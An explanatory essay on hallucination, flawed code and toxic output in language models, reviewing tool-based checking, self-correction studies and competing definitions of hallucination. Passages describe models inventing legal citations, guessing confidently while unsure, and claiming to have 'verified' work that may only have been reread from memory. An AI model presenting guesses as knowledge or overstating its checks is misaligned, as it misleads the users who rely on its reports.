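# Hallucination, flawed code and toxic output in language models, and the tools that check for them

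## Three failures, three standards, three kinds of tool

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, a piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People use such models, through products like ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions, draft documents and write software. Much of the output is good, but some is bad in ways that are easy to miss. A model can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth (researchers call this hallucination), write a program that does the wrong thing, or produce abusive text. A common remedy is to check the output with an outside tool, such as a search engine, and have the model revise whatever fails. How much this can fix depends on the standard the output must meet, which is quite different for a legal citation, a program and a remark about somebody's neighbour.

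### An example of each

Some of the best-documented hallucinations come from court cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that an attorney suing the city of Cleveland filed a brief in 2025 that cited four nonexistent cases. The city pointed out the problem, and the federal court, which could not find the cases with standard research tools either, ordered the attorney to produce copies. The attorney submitted 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing, the attorney offered three substitutes, which came from other courts and years or had slightly different names, and eventually confirmed using AI to draft the brief. The court imposed a $7,500 penalty. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended the attorney indefinitely for this and several unrelated violations.

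The pattern goes back at least to 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recalls in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 logged for the last quarter by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is large. (The database can only contain inventions that a court noticed.)

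*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an early code-writing model, includes a problem that shows how code can be flawed. The task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting positions from zero. A model might write a function that adds up all the elements in even positions, whether or not they are odd. This function runs without an error message and returns the correct answer, 12, for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. But for 30, 13, 24, 321 it returns 54 instead of 0. The largest version of the 2021 model solved this problem in about 17% of single attempts.

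To study toxic output in *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages, cut each in two, and had five language models continue from the first half. For example, a model might continue "My new neighbour came round on Sunday and" with "the idiot would not shut up". All five models sometimes produced toxic text from harmless openings like this one.

### Where the grouping comes from

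In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) listed these three failures together as reasons why people distrust language models, and proposed one method for addressing all three. They observed that people check their own drafts with tools, using a search engine for facts and a code interpreter (the program that runs code and reports errors) for bugs. A model could do the same and then revise its draft. The list is worded identically in the version they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

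The comparison with people covers only two of the three failures. People who wonder whether a remark is offensive usually ask a friend or think about who will read it, rather than run a program. To check for toxicity, Gou and colleagues used Perspective API, a service that scores comments for rudeness. It is itself a model, trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, which makes it closer to an opinion poll of past readers than to an encyclopedia or an interpreter.

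Gou and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for faulty code and Gehman and colleagues for toxicity, and both citations fit. For hallucination, which they describe as inaccurate or untruthful responses, they cite *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), which defines the term differently. Under its definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the source document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true. In one example, a system summarising a BBC article about the London mayoral election added the year, 2016. The year is correct, but it counts as a hallucination because the article never mentions it.

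How much this matters in practice depends on how often unsupported additions are true. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong, so mostly the same text would count as hallucination under either definition. That may not hold for a model with better background knowledge. Gou and colleagues were aware of the distinction (they remark that earlier work mostly concerned faithfulness to a source), but their three-item list is too short to include it.

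The choice of these three failures was probably practical. The method needs tools that take in text and return text, and in 2023 such tools were already available for checking facts, programs and rudeness. The experiments were narrower still, since the only code they tested was small programs for solving arithmetic word problems. They did not cover security, for instance.

### Three standards

A statement that a particular court decided a case is true or false regardless of what anyone wants from it. The standard for hallucination is therefore the state of the world or, in a task like summarising, the source document. A tool has no direct access to the world, so at best it can report whether its records agree with the claim.

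Code is different because a program is right or wrong only relative to a request. The function that returns 54 is wrong because the task said "odd". If the task had been to add up all the elements in even positions, the same function would have been right. Programmers call a description of what a program should do its specification. Chen and colleagues used a set of unit tests in place of a specification, each pairing an input with the output the program should give. This works well as long as the tests capture what the person wanted, and somebody can usually ask that person.

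No one can definitively settle a dispute over whether a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues report that Perspective API counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Reasonable people disagree about what is rude, and even more about what is unreasonable. Gehman and colleagues note that the people who label text for hate-speech research often disagree, partly because who they are affects what they perceive. They also cite earlier findings that automated detectors overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. A website operator can write a policy that turns part of the question into something like a specification. This makes it easier to settle whether a remark breaks the policy, but people then argue about whether the policy is a good one.

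The table below sets out what follows for the tools. "Pass" means that the tool found nothing wrong.

| Failure | Standard | Typical tool | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The state of the world, or a given source | Search engine, citation database | Some record matches the claim |
| Flawed code | A specification | Interpreter running a set of tests | The program gave the right output on the inputs tried |
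| Toxic output | A contested social norm | Toxicity classifier | The score fell below a cut-off that somebody chose |

The cut-off in the last row is a choice. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if its Perspective API score, an estimated probability, was above 0.5. Gou and colleagues had their models keep revising a text until its score fell below 0.1 or the models ran out of attempts. A remark that scores 0.3 is acceptable under the first rule but needs revision under the second, and no further fact about the remark would show which rule is correct.

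### Checkers and their mistakes

Here, a *checker* consists of a tool and any model that reads its result, which together accept or reject an output. In Gou and colleagues' programming experiments, for example, the interpreter returned an error message or a final number. If it returned a number, the language model still had to judge whether that number answered the question, because the interpreter reliably showed what the program did but could not show what it should have done.

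*External feedback* is information about an output that comes from outside the model that wrote it. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists four sources: other trained models, tools, bodies of knowledge, and evaluation metrics. It contrasts external feedback with self-feedback, where the model grades its own work. The distinction matters because models have often been poor at grading themselves. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, but found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone.

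That finding depends heavily on the checker being reliable, and checkers make mistakes too. A *false acceptance* is a bad output that the checker passes. The function that ignores "odd" could easily be falsely accepted. The problem statement in Chen and colleagues' collection gives three sample lists, and the function returns the right answer for 5, 8, 7, 1 and for 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, where the answer is 9. It fails only on the list that begins with 30, so a checker that tested only the other two lists would accept it.

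A *false rejection* occurs when a checker rejects a good output. Hicks describes a service from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. The service compares the citations in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it cannot find. If a genuine decision were missing from the collection, the service would flag it just as it would an invented one.

Whether a checker has made a mistake depends on the standard. If a checker compares the London summary with the BBC article and rejects "2016", it is correct under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, but it has made a false rejection if the user only wanted to know what is true. The Cleveland brief cited four invented cases, and the court found that the attorney had also misrepresented the legal significance of seven others. A citation lookup would flag the four and presumably pass the seven. Passing them is correct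 if the standard is whether the cases exist, but those are seven false acceptances if the standard is whether the brief cites them properly. Hicks acknowledges this limit and recommends reading the cited case carefully.

### What the list leaves out

Some failures belong to two classes. Models sometimes write code that imports a package (a bundle of ready-made code by somebody else) that does not exist. This is flawed code because the program will not run. The package is also a made-up reference, like an invented court case, and Pan and colleagues include citing nonexistent sources in their description of hallucination. The label affects which tool a person chooses. An interpreter reports that the import failed, but it also does so when a real package is not installed. A search of the package index shows whether the package exists.

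Faulty reasoning is a bigger gap because the list omits it entirely. One example is the argument "Whales are mammals; many mammals live on land; therefore whales breathe air." All three statements are true, and a search engine would find support for each, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Pan and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning and make it one of four types of error, alongside hallucination, flawed code, and toxic, biased and harmful content. (Their abstract leaves out flawed code, which suggests that these lists were not treated as fixed.) The standard here is whether each step logically supports the next, so a checker has to look at the steps together.

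Pan and colleagues' wider third category is also an improvement, because most people would want a checker to block instructions for making a poison even if they were accurate and polite.

Other omissions have no obvious tool to detect them. Hicks reports that in recent tests of AI-written legal briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. They can do this in a brief whose cases are all real and whose quotations are all exact. In Hicks's account, a lawyer who knows the client and the case catches these errors. As invented citations become rarer, such errors will probably make up a larger share of the total.

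*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) instead merges classes, by extending factuality to any claim that evidence can support "under specific rules". The rule may be agreement with an encyclopedia, a check that runs in Python, or the laws of arithmetic. Wrong code and wrong sums then count as factual errors, and one procedure serves four tasks. It uses Google Search for general questions, Python for code, a calculation for maths problems, and Google Scholar for the references in literature reviews. The tasks don't include detecting toxicity, and although a written moderation policy might qualify as a "specific rule", the procedure would then establish only whether a text agrees with the policy.

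The merger seems right for arithmetic, where a program can check that 30 divided by 3 is 10, though not whether division was the right operation. For code, it hides the question of where the specification comes from. Users seldom supply tests with a request, so Chern and colleagues have a language model write three test inputs and three solutions of its own. They run those solutions, take the majority output for each input as correct, and compare the output of the code under examination with it. The check does run the code, but it judges the results by the model's other attempts. If two of the three solutions ignore the word "odd", a correct function can fail the check and the faulty one can pass.

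## The loop of checking and revising

A checker can only accept or reject an output. To improve the output, the model also needs a *critique*, an account of what is wrong with the draft. In CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, the model uses a tool to help it write the critique, then revises the draft and checks it again. This requires no extra training, because a few worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do.

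### The algorithm

CRITIC starts with a task, a prompt containing the worked examples, one or more tools, and a maximum number of corrections, *n*. It then runs as follows:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The model checks the answer with the tool, for instance by writing a search query. The software pastes the tool's result into the text, and the model continues from there until it has written a critique.
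3. If the critique indicates that the answer is correct, the loop stops and returns that answer.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, working from the task, the old answer and the critique.
5. The loop goes back to step 2. After *n* corrections it returns the latest answer, which nothing has checked.

One example in the paper is a question about the name of the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, an English county. The model first answered Darryl Keen. When prompted for the problem with this answer, the model went through two checks copied from the worked examples. It first checked whether the answer was plausible, which it was, since the question called for a name and "Darryl Keen" is a name. It then wrote search queries to check whether the answer was true. Searching for the question found nothing useful. According to a page found by searching for the proposed answer, Keen had held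 the post until July 2021, and a further search showed that Alex Woodman took over that September. The revised answer gave both names with their dates.

This was a clear improvement, but it lowered the answer's F1 score, one of the measures that Gou and colleagues used. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If *p* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *r* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). The reference was still "Darryl Keen", so the outdated first answer would have scored 1. Both words also appear in the revised answer, so *r* is 1, but they are only two of its ten words, so *p* is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

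### The experiments of 2023

For factual questions, the tool was Google. The model could search up to seven times, and each search returned at most 400 characters from the top page. The loop allowed up to three corrections, but stopped early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. The test used 500 questions from each of three public collections (AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA).

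For arithmetic word problems, the model wrote a short Python program and used a Python interpreter as its tool. The loop allowed up to four corrections and could stop early in the same way.

For toxicity, the model continued 1,000 harmless openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. The tool, Perspective API, gave each continuation an overall toxicity score and separate scores for attributes such as insult and profanity. The critique reported the highest attribute score in a fixed format, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The loop allowed up to four corrections and stopped once the overall score fell below 10%.

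For questions and programs, then, the loop ended when the answer stopped changing, which is a different test from the one in step 3. The difference matters in one of the arithmetic examples. In a dance class, 20% of the students take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. The first program subtracted 20 and 25 from 100 and put hip-hop at 55%. In its critique, the model checked the program line by line and found no error. It then wrote a "better solution" anyway, which gave the correct answer, 60%, so the improvement came from trying again rather than from the critique. Under step 3 as written, the loop would have returned 55%.

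The table shows the results for ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of early 2023). The scores are now outdated, and comparing the columns is more useful than the scores themselves. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100. The toxicity figure is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of the same opening scores above 50%.

| Task | Measure | First draft | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
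|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (mean of three collections) | F1, higher is better | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| GSM8k (school maths problems) | % solved | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems) | % solved | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (maths problems with tables) | % solved | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Toxicity | Probability, lower is better | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.040 |

In the runs without the tool, the model still checked and revised its output but had no outside information. It made up the search evidence for questions, did not see what happened when its code ran, and estimated the toxicity score itself.

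The tool made the biggest difference for toxicity, where revising without it was slightly worse than not revising at all. However, Perspective API also graded this experiment, so the same scores that guided the revisions were used to evaluate them. The tool also helped a lot with questions, where ChatGPT's mean F1 rose by 7.7 points with Google and by 2.33 without it. The smaller gain is about what ChatGPT got from *self-consistency*, which means answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. A vote among ten answers scored 64.6. With text-davinci-003, the other OpenAI model in the experiments, revising without Google lowered mean F1 by 0.03.

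ChatGPT's programs got most of their improvement without the interpreter. On GSM8k, the loop added 5.7 points with the tool and 4.5 without it. text-davinci-003 did need the interpreter on this test, gaining about 2 points with it and losing 1.8 without it. A hand count of the errors suggests why the tool added so little for ChatGPT. The first programs got 363 of the 1,319 GSM8k test problems wrong. Only 21 of those programs failed with an error message, and another 61 returned an absurd value, such as a negative count. The remaining 281 ran normally and returned a believable number, so the interpreter's output did not show that the model had misread the problem or left out a condition.

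Absurd values were the easiest errors to repair. CRITIC repaired 57% of them, but only 27% of the misreadings. One problem is to find how many guests would make two party venues cost the same, where the first charges $200 plus $5 a head for food and the second charges $25 a head with food included. A program that divided 200 by 25 + 5 returned 6.67 guests. The critique was that the number of guests has to be whole, and the next version divided by 25 − 5 and got 10. This clue would have been missing if the wrong formula had happened to give a whole number. In total, CRITIC repaired 117 wrong programs and broke 41 right ones, and this net gain of 76 accounts for the 5.7 points.

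These results are weak evidence about larger software, because the programs were only a few lines long, had no tests and contained hardly anything that could crash. An interpreter can give far more feedback on a program that calls other people's code and has tests.

### How good the critiques were

Gou and colleagues also measured how well ChatGPT could judge its own answers to the factual questions. Without search, its verdicts on HotpotQA were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. On TriviaQA they were right 83.8% of the time, which is below the 86.4% it would have scored by calling every answer correct. With search, its accuracy rose to 76.5% on HotpotQA and 88.2% on TriviaQA.

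Even then, the model can misjudge a correct result from the tool. One question asks, in garbled English, for the city of the conference that the Tennessee Volunteers, a college football team, belong to. The model answered Birmingham, where the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters, and a search confirmed this. The model nevertheless rejected the answer in its critique, saying that it answered a different question, and changed it to Knoxville, where the team plays. The reference answer was Birmingham, so this was a false rejection caused by the model's reading of the question.

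Some of the gain may also come from access to Google rather than from checking. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* calls it unfair to compare a first answer written from memory with a revision made using a search engine, because the model could have searched before writing the first answer. (The objection doesn't apply to code interpreters, since there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.) Gou and colleagues also ran the fairer comparison. When ChatGPT searched while composing its first answer, mean F1 was 61.6, and CRITIC raised it to 68.0. Most of that rise came from TriviaQA, where searching at the start had lowered F1 to 69.8, from 79.2 when answering from memory. On HotpotQA the correction made no real difference, with F1 at 50.2 before and 50.0 after. Checking therefore seems to add something beyond access to Google, but less reliably than the headline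 gain of 7.7 points suggests.

### The oracle setting

Gou and colleagues also report scores for an *oracle* setting, in which CRITIC used the benchmark's answer key to revise only the wrong answers. ChatGPT's score on GSM8k then rose to 83.9 instead of 78.2. Nobody could use this setting in practice, because a person with the answer key would not need the model. It is a legitimate way to estimate what a perfect checker would allow, and Gou and colleagues label it clearly. But some other researchers have presented such scores as evidence that models can correct themselves, which is badly misleading.

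One reason is that, with the answer key, the loop never revises an answer that is already right. The 41 correct programs that CRITIC broke on GSM8k would have stayed correct, which by itself would have raised the score to about 81.4. The loop also stops as soon as a revision happens to be right, so later revisions cannot make it wrong. This probably accounts for the rest of the difference.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, express the effect of a round of revision as a formula. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before the round, *k* the share of right answers that the model keeps, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The share of right answers after the round is then

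*kA* + *f*(1 − *A*).

With an answer key, *k* is 1, so accuracy cannot fall. As long as *f* is above zero, accuracy approaches 100% over enough rounds, even if the fixes are lucky guesses rather than the result of insight.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gives an idea of how much of the gain from revising could be luck. GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question, and then revised its answers for up to two rounds. When the answer key was used to stop revision at a correct answer, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Picking at random among the untried options, instead of revising, would have fixed a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total, for a final score of 87.9%. Nearly all of the apparent self-correction could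 therefore have come from the answer key. Without the key, GPT-3.5's revisions lowered its score to 41.8%.

Gou and colleagues also compared revising with critiques to generating fresh answers on their factual questions, giving both methods access to the answer key. For ChatGPT, revising with critiques scored 3.3 points higher on average, measured by exact matches with the reference. For the largest LLaMA-2 model on HotpotQA, fresh answers scored higher, at 44.2% to 39.5%. Critiques can help, but a score obtained with the answer key does not by itself show that they do.

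### The case against self-correction without a tool

*Intrinsic self-correction* means that a model revises its own output with no external feedback. It is appealing because it needs only a few extra prompts. It is also slightly odd, as Huang and colleagues point out, because a model that can give the right answer might be expected to give it the first time. One possible reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, as it often is for people. Researchers disagree about whether that holds for language models.

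Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with three prompts in sequence. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. Across four models and three tests of reasoning and knowledge, accuracy never rose and usually fell. After two rounds on GSM8k, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 dropped by only about a point, because it kept its original answer three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

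Some of this damage came from the wording of the prompts. The prompt for GPT-3.5 told it to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. This strongly encourages the model to switch answers on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are usually somewhat relevant to the question. More neutral wordings did less harm. When the prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8k score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Still, none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 improved the scores.

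They also argue that earlier positive results relied on unfair comparisons. Revising takes several calls to the model, so it should be compared with another method that makes as many calls. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8k, above the 76.7% from a single answer but below the 88.2% from a majority vote among nine separate answers.

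Other gains disappeared when the first prompt was better. One task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked which words were missing, so the apparent self-correction came mostly from stating the requirement late. Adding the requirement to the first prompt raised the share of words used to 81.8%, higher than any of the revised versions had achieved, and revising then lowered it to 75.1%.

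*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found the same fault in several studies of toxic or harmful output, where the first prompt never asked for harmless text and the model "corrected" itself once a later prompt asked for it. In Self-Refine, a well-known method, some of the worked examples in the first prompt were wrong for the task. The survey concludes that models use reliable feedback well but have trouble producing it themselves.

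The survey allows for exceptions, though, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can then ask itself about each name separately. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning, which is what they tested, and they think that models may judge tone or safety better than they judge an argument. That is plausible, but the toxicity experiment with ChatGPT does not support it, since the model's own estimates of toxicity did not help.

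### Later evidence of gains

More recent studies have found improvements without a tool, some of them large. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to compare correction methods on seven tests, using about 100 questions from each. Self-Refine raised the average score across several models by 5.3 points on GSM8k, 6.7 on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 22.1 on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). RCI, another method without tools, made little difference on most tests and lowered scores on code by 5.3 points.

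The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks. The average score before correction was 18.6%, but GPQA normally offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score below chance suggests that something about the first prompt or the answer format lowered the scores. The second prompt may only have fixed that problem, as in the other cases where the first prompt was weak.

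The same benchmark compares Reflexion with and without tools. In Reflexion, the model writes itself a note about what went wrong and then tries again. It lost 18.8 points on GSM8k without tools and gained 3.4 with them. But tools did not always help, as CRITIC itself lowered the GSM8k average by 9.0 points, from a baseline that was by then 86.5%.

Yang and colleagues' formula helps explain why a method can succeed on one test and fail on another. Tie and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard tests, using a method that has the model write and answer its own verification questions. It fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. If those rates held everywhere, a model that started at 60% accuracy would rise to about 72%, while one that started at 95% would fall to about 90%. The break-even point is about 84%. The rates vary between tasks, so this is only a rough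 guide. But it means that revising can lower a strong model's accuracy by much more than it can raise it, unless the model almost never spoils a right answer.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where that condition might hold. Their clearest case is SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find values for many true-or-false variables that make a long formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting them into the formula. All five models in the study improved. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and the strongest, Gemini Pro, from 97% to 100%. The models replaced a correct solution with a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

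Results on the other tasks were mixed. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but this was probably not correction. The model lost nearly two thirds of its right answers (8.5 points) and gained 15 points on other questions. A model that could identify its mistakes would have kept most of its right answers. This looks more like picking again, which tends to help when the first pick is usually wrong.

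Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting, which might have achieved some of the same gains more simply. But the SAT result is hard to dismiss, and it fits the exception that *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* had already made for answers that are easy to check. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Asking a model to review its work can help when the check is mechanical enough for the model to do reliably, though a short program could often do the same check. A model is much worse at checking a factual statement from memory, because its only evidence against an error is the same memory that produced it.

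### Reasoning models

Most of the models in these experiments answered more or less directly. A *reasoning model* writes out its work at length before answering, and may try an approach, find a problem with it and start again. Developers typically train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example.

Reasoning models check their work before they give a first answer. This checking is still intrinsic, because no outside information enters, but the models learn it in training, whereas Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to review its answer. Training can also legitimately use an answer key to identify which habits of checking lead to right answers, and the model can then use those habits on problems that have no key. The evidence from Huang and colleagues against intrinsic self-correction is therefore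 no reason to think that a reasoning model's own checks are useless.

Evidence that another review helps a reasoning model, however, is poor. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested four standard revision methods on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, using puzzles and competition maths. All four lowered average accuracy, from 73% to between 49% and 72% for o3-mini and from 69% to between 45% and 63% for DeepSeek-R1. The lowest figures may exaggerate the problem. With one method, o3-mini's accuracy on a number puzzle fell from 87% to zero, which looks more like a failure to give answers in the required form than a failure of arithmetic.

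Their own method did better, raising the averages to 78% and 72%. It has the model describe the task in general terms (its variables, constraints and problem type) and then solve it again. This seems closer to a fresh attempt with better instructions than to finding a mistake. Tie and colleagues also report little extra benefit for reasoning models, but they base this mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which few others would call a reasoning model. Both studies compare final answers before and after a request to revise, so they do not measure how many errors the models had already caught while reasoning. Current models are considerably stronger than any of these. If they also catch more of their own errors before answering, even fewer will remain to be found after a routine request to "check your work".

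Unlike reasoning alone, checking with a tool brings in information that the model does not have. A reasoning model can recheck a sum and find a mistake, and it would probably see that 25% of the remaining dancers is not 25% of the class. But if its training data ended before September 2021, it cannot work out by reasoning who became Hertfordshire's chief fire officer that month. At best, it could work out that its information may be old and that it should look up the answer.

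Many systems now check their work both from memory and with tools, pausing partway through to run a search or a program. It can be hard to tell from the final answer which kind of check took place. "I have verified this" may mean that the model ran a search or only that it reviewed its answer from memory, and the user has to open the log of tool calls to find out.

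## What counts as hallucination and how it is measured

A model with old training data might still name Darryl Keen as Hertfordshire's chief fire officer. Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers compare a model's output with the document it was given, some with the facts, and some with its training data. The choice affects how to score a model that says "I don't know", and sometimes which model looks more reliable.

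### One sentence under three definitions

Suppose a user pastes in a news report about a warehouse fire and asks for a summary. The report mentions the county's chief fire officer but gives no name. The model's training data end in early 2021, and its summary includes the sentence "Hertfordshire's chief fire officer is Darryl Keen."

Under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, this is a hallucination whatever the date, because the report does not support the name. If the standard is the state of the world, the answer depends only on the date. The sentence was true in the spring of 2021, when Keen held the post, and false in 2022, when Alex Woodman did.

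*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a third standard. It reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. The summary is still a hallucination by this standard, since the input does not support the name. If the user had asked who the chief fire officer was, the same sentence would be out of date but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

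| Situation | Unsupported by the source? | False about the world? | Inconsistent with input or training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, spring 2021 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summary, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain question, 2022 | No source to compare | Yes | No |

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factual inaccuracy because the two have different remedies. Training a model to refuse to answer when its confidence is low reduces hallucination but gives it no new facts. Giving it newer documents improves its accuracy.

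The third definition is useful to developers for this reason, but I expect few users would want it, since repeating a popular myth from the training data would not count as hallucination. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence and classify TruthfulQA, a well-known test built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, not hallucination. The definition is also hard for outsiders to apply, because few people can search a commercial model's training data.

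Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For each run, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" Since the answers should all be in the training data, a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 4% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 45% of the rest. Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% and gave wrong answers to 27% of the rest. A companion test asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, so only a refusal is correct.

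### Naming the reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these definitions together. They define hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that becomes visible in the output. To apply this, the designer of a test has to specify three things:

- the *reference world*, meaning whatever settles what is true (a document, a database, the position on a chessboard);
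- the *view*, meaning the part of that world the model can see;
- the *conflict policy*, meaning which source wins when two disagree.

The tester then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

Their opening example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes priority over the real world, but correct if the real world takes priority. Likewise, the sentence about Keen is false when checked against the fire service's records for 2022 but true when checked against a copy of the web from early 2021.

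The scheme also covers actions. In another example, a user tells a web-browsing agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a Submit button has hallucinated it, whereas one that reads both buttons correctly and then presses "Cancel" has made a planning error.

A program can check a model's answers about an artificial world, so nobody has to label them by hand. For example, it can work out from a chess position whether White can capture the black queen in one move. Liu and colleagues have built a benchmark, HalluWorld, from chess, grid-based worlds and computer-terminal tasks.

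The definition is less unified than the paper's title suggests. Maynez and colleagues count the year 2016 in the London election summary as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues would label it "unknown" unless the test also had a rule that anything missing from the article counts as false. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude what they call incentive errors, where a model is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition cannot exclude these errors because it refers only to the claims and the reference world, and a confident guess can have the same wording as a sincere mistake.

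The three specifications are still useful, because readers can learn little from a developer's claim of 40% fewer hallucinations until they know what the output was compared with. Below, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood about the real world, since most short-answer tests measure that.

### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

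In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to be more useful, which includes trying to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the collection contains none, and that during post-training the usual tests give developers a reason to keep models that guess.

The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. It "accepts" a statement if the probability is above a cut-off of 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Let *V* be the number of valid statements, *m* the share of the test that the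 model sorts wrongly, and *g* the share of errors in what the model itself writes. Then

*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because otherwise the model could predict better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

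The 2 comes from the two ways to sort a statement wrongly. The first is to accept an error, which requires the model to give it a probability above 1/*E*. The error's weight in the sorting test is only half of 1/*E*, so it adds at least twice as much to *g* as to *m*. The second is to reject a valid statement because its probability is too low. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, as a group, the same total probability that they have in the training text. The valid ones can receive very little of this, at most *V*/*E*, so the rest must go to errors.

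The bound can be applied to questions about birthdays. In the version for questions, *V* and *E* count the valid and wrong responses to a single question. A question about one person's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19.5% of its own answers about birthdays will be false.

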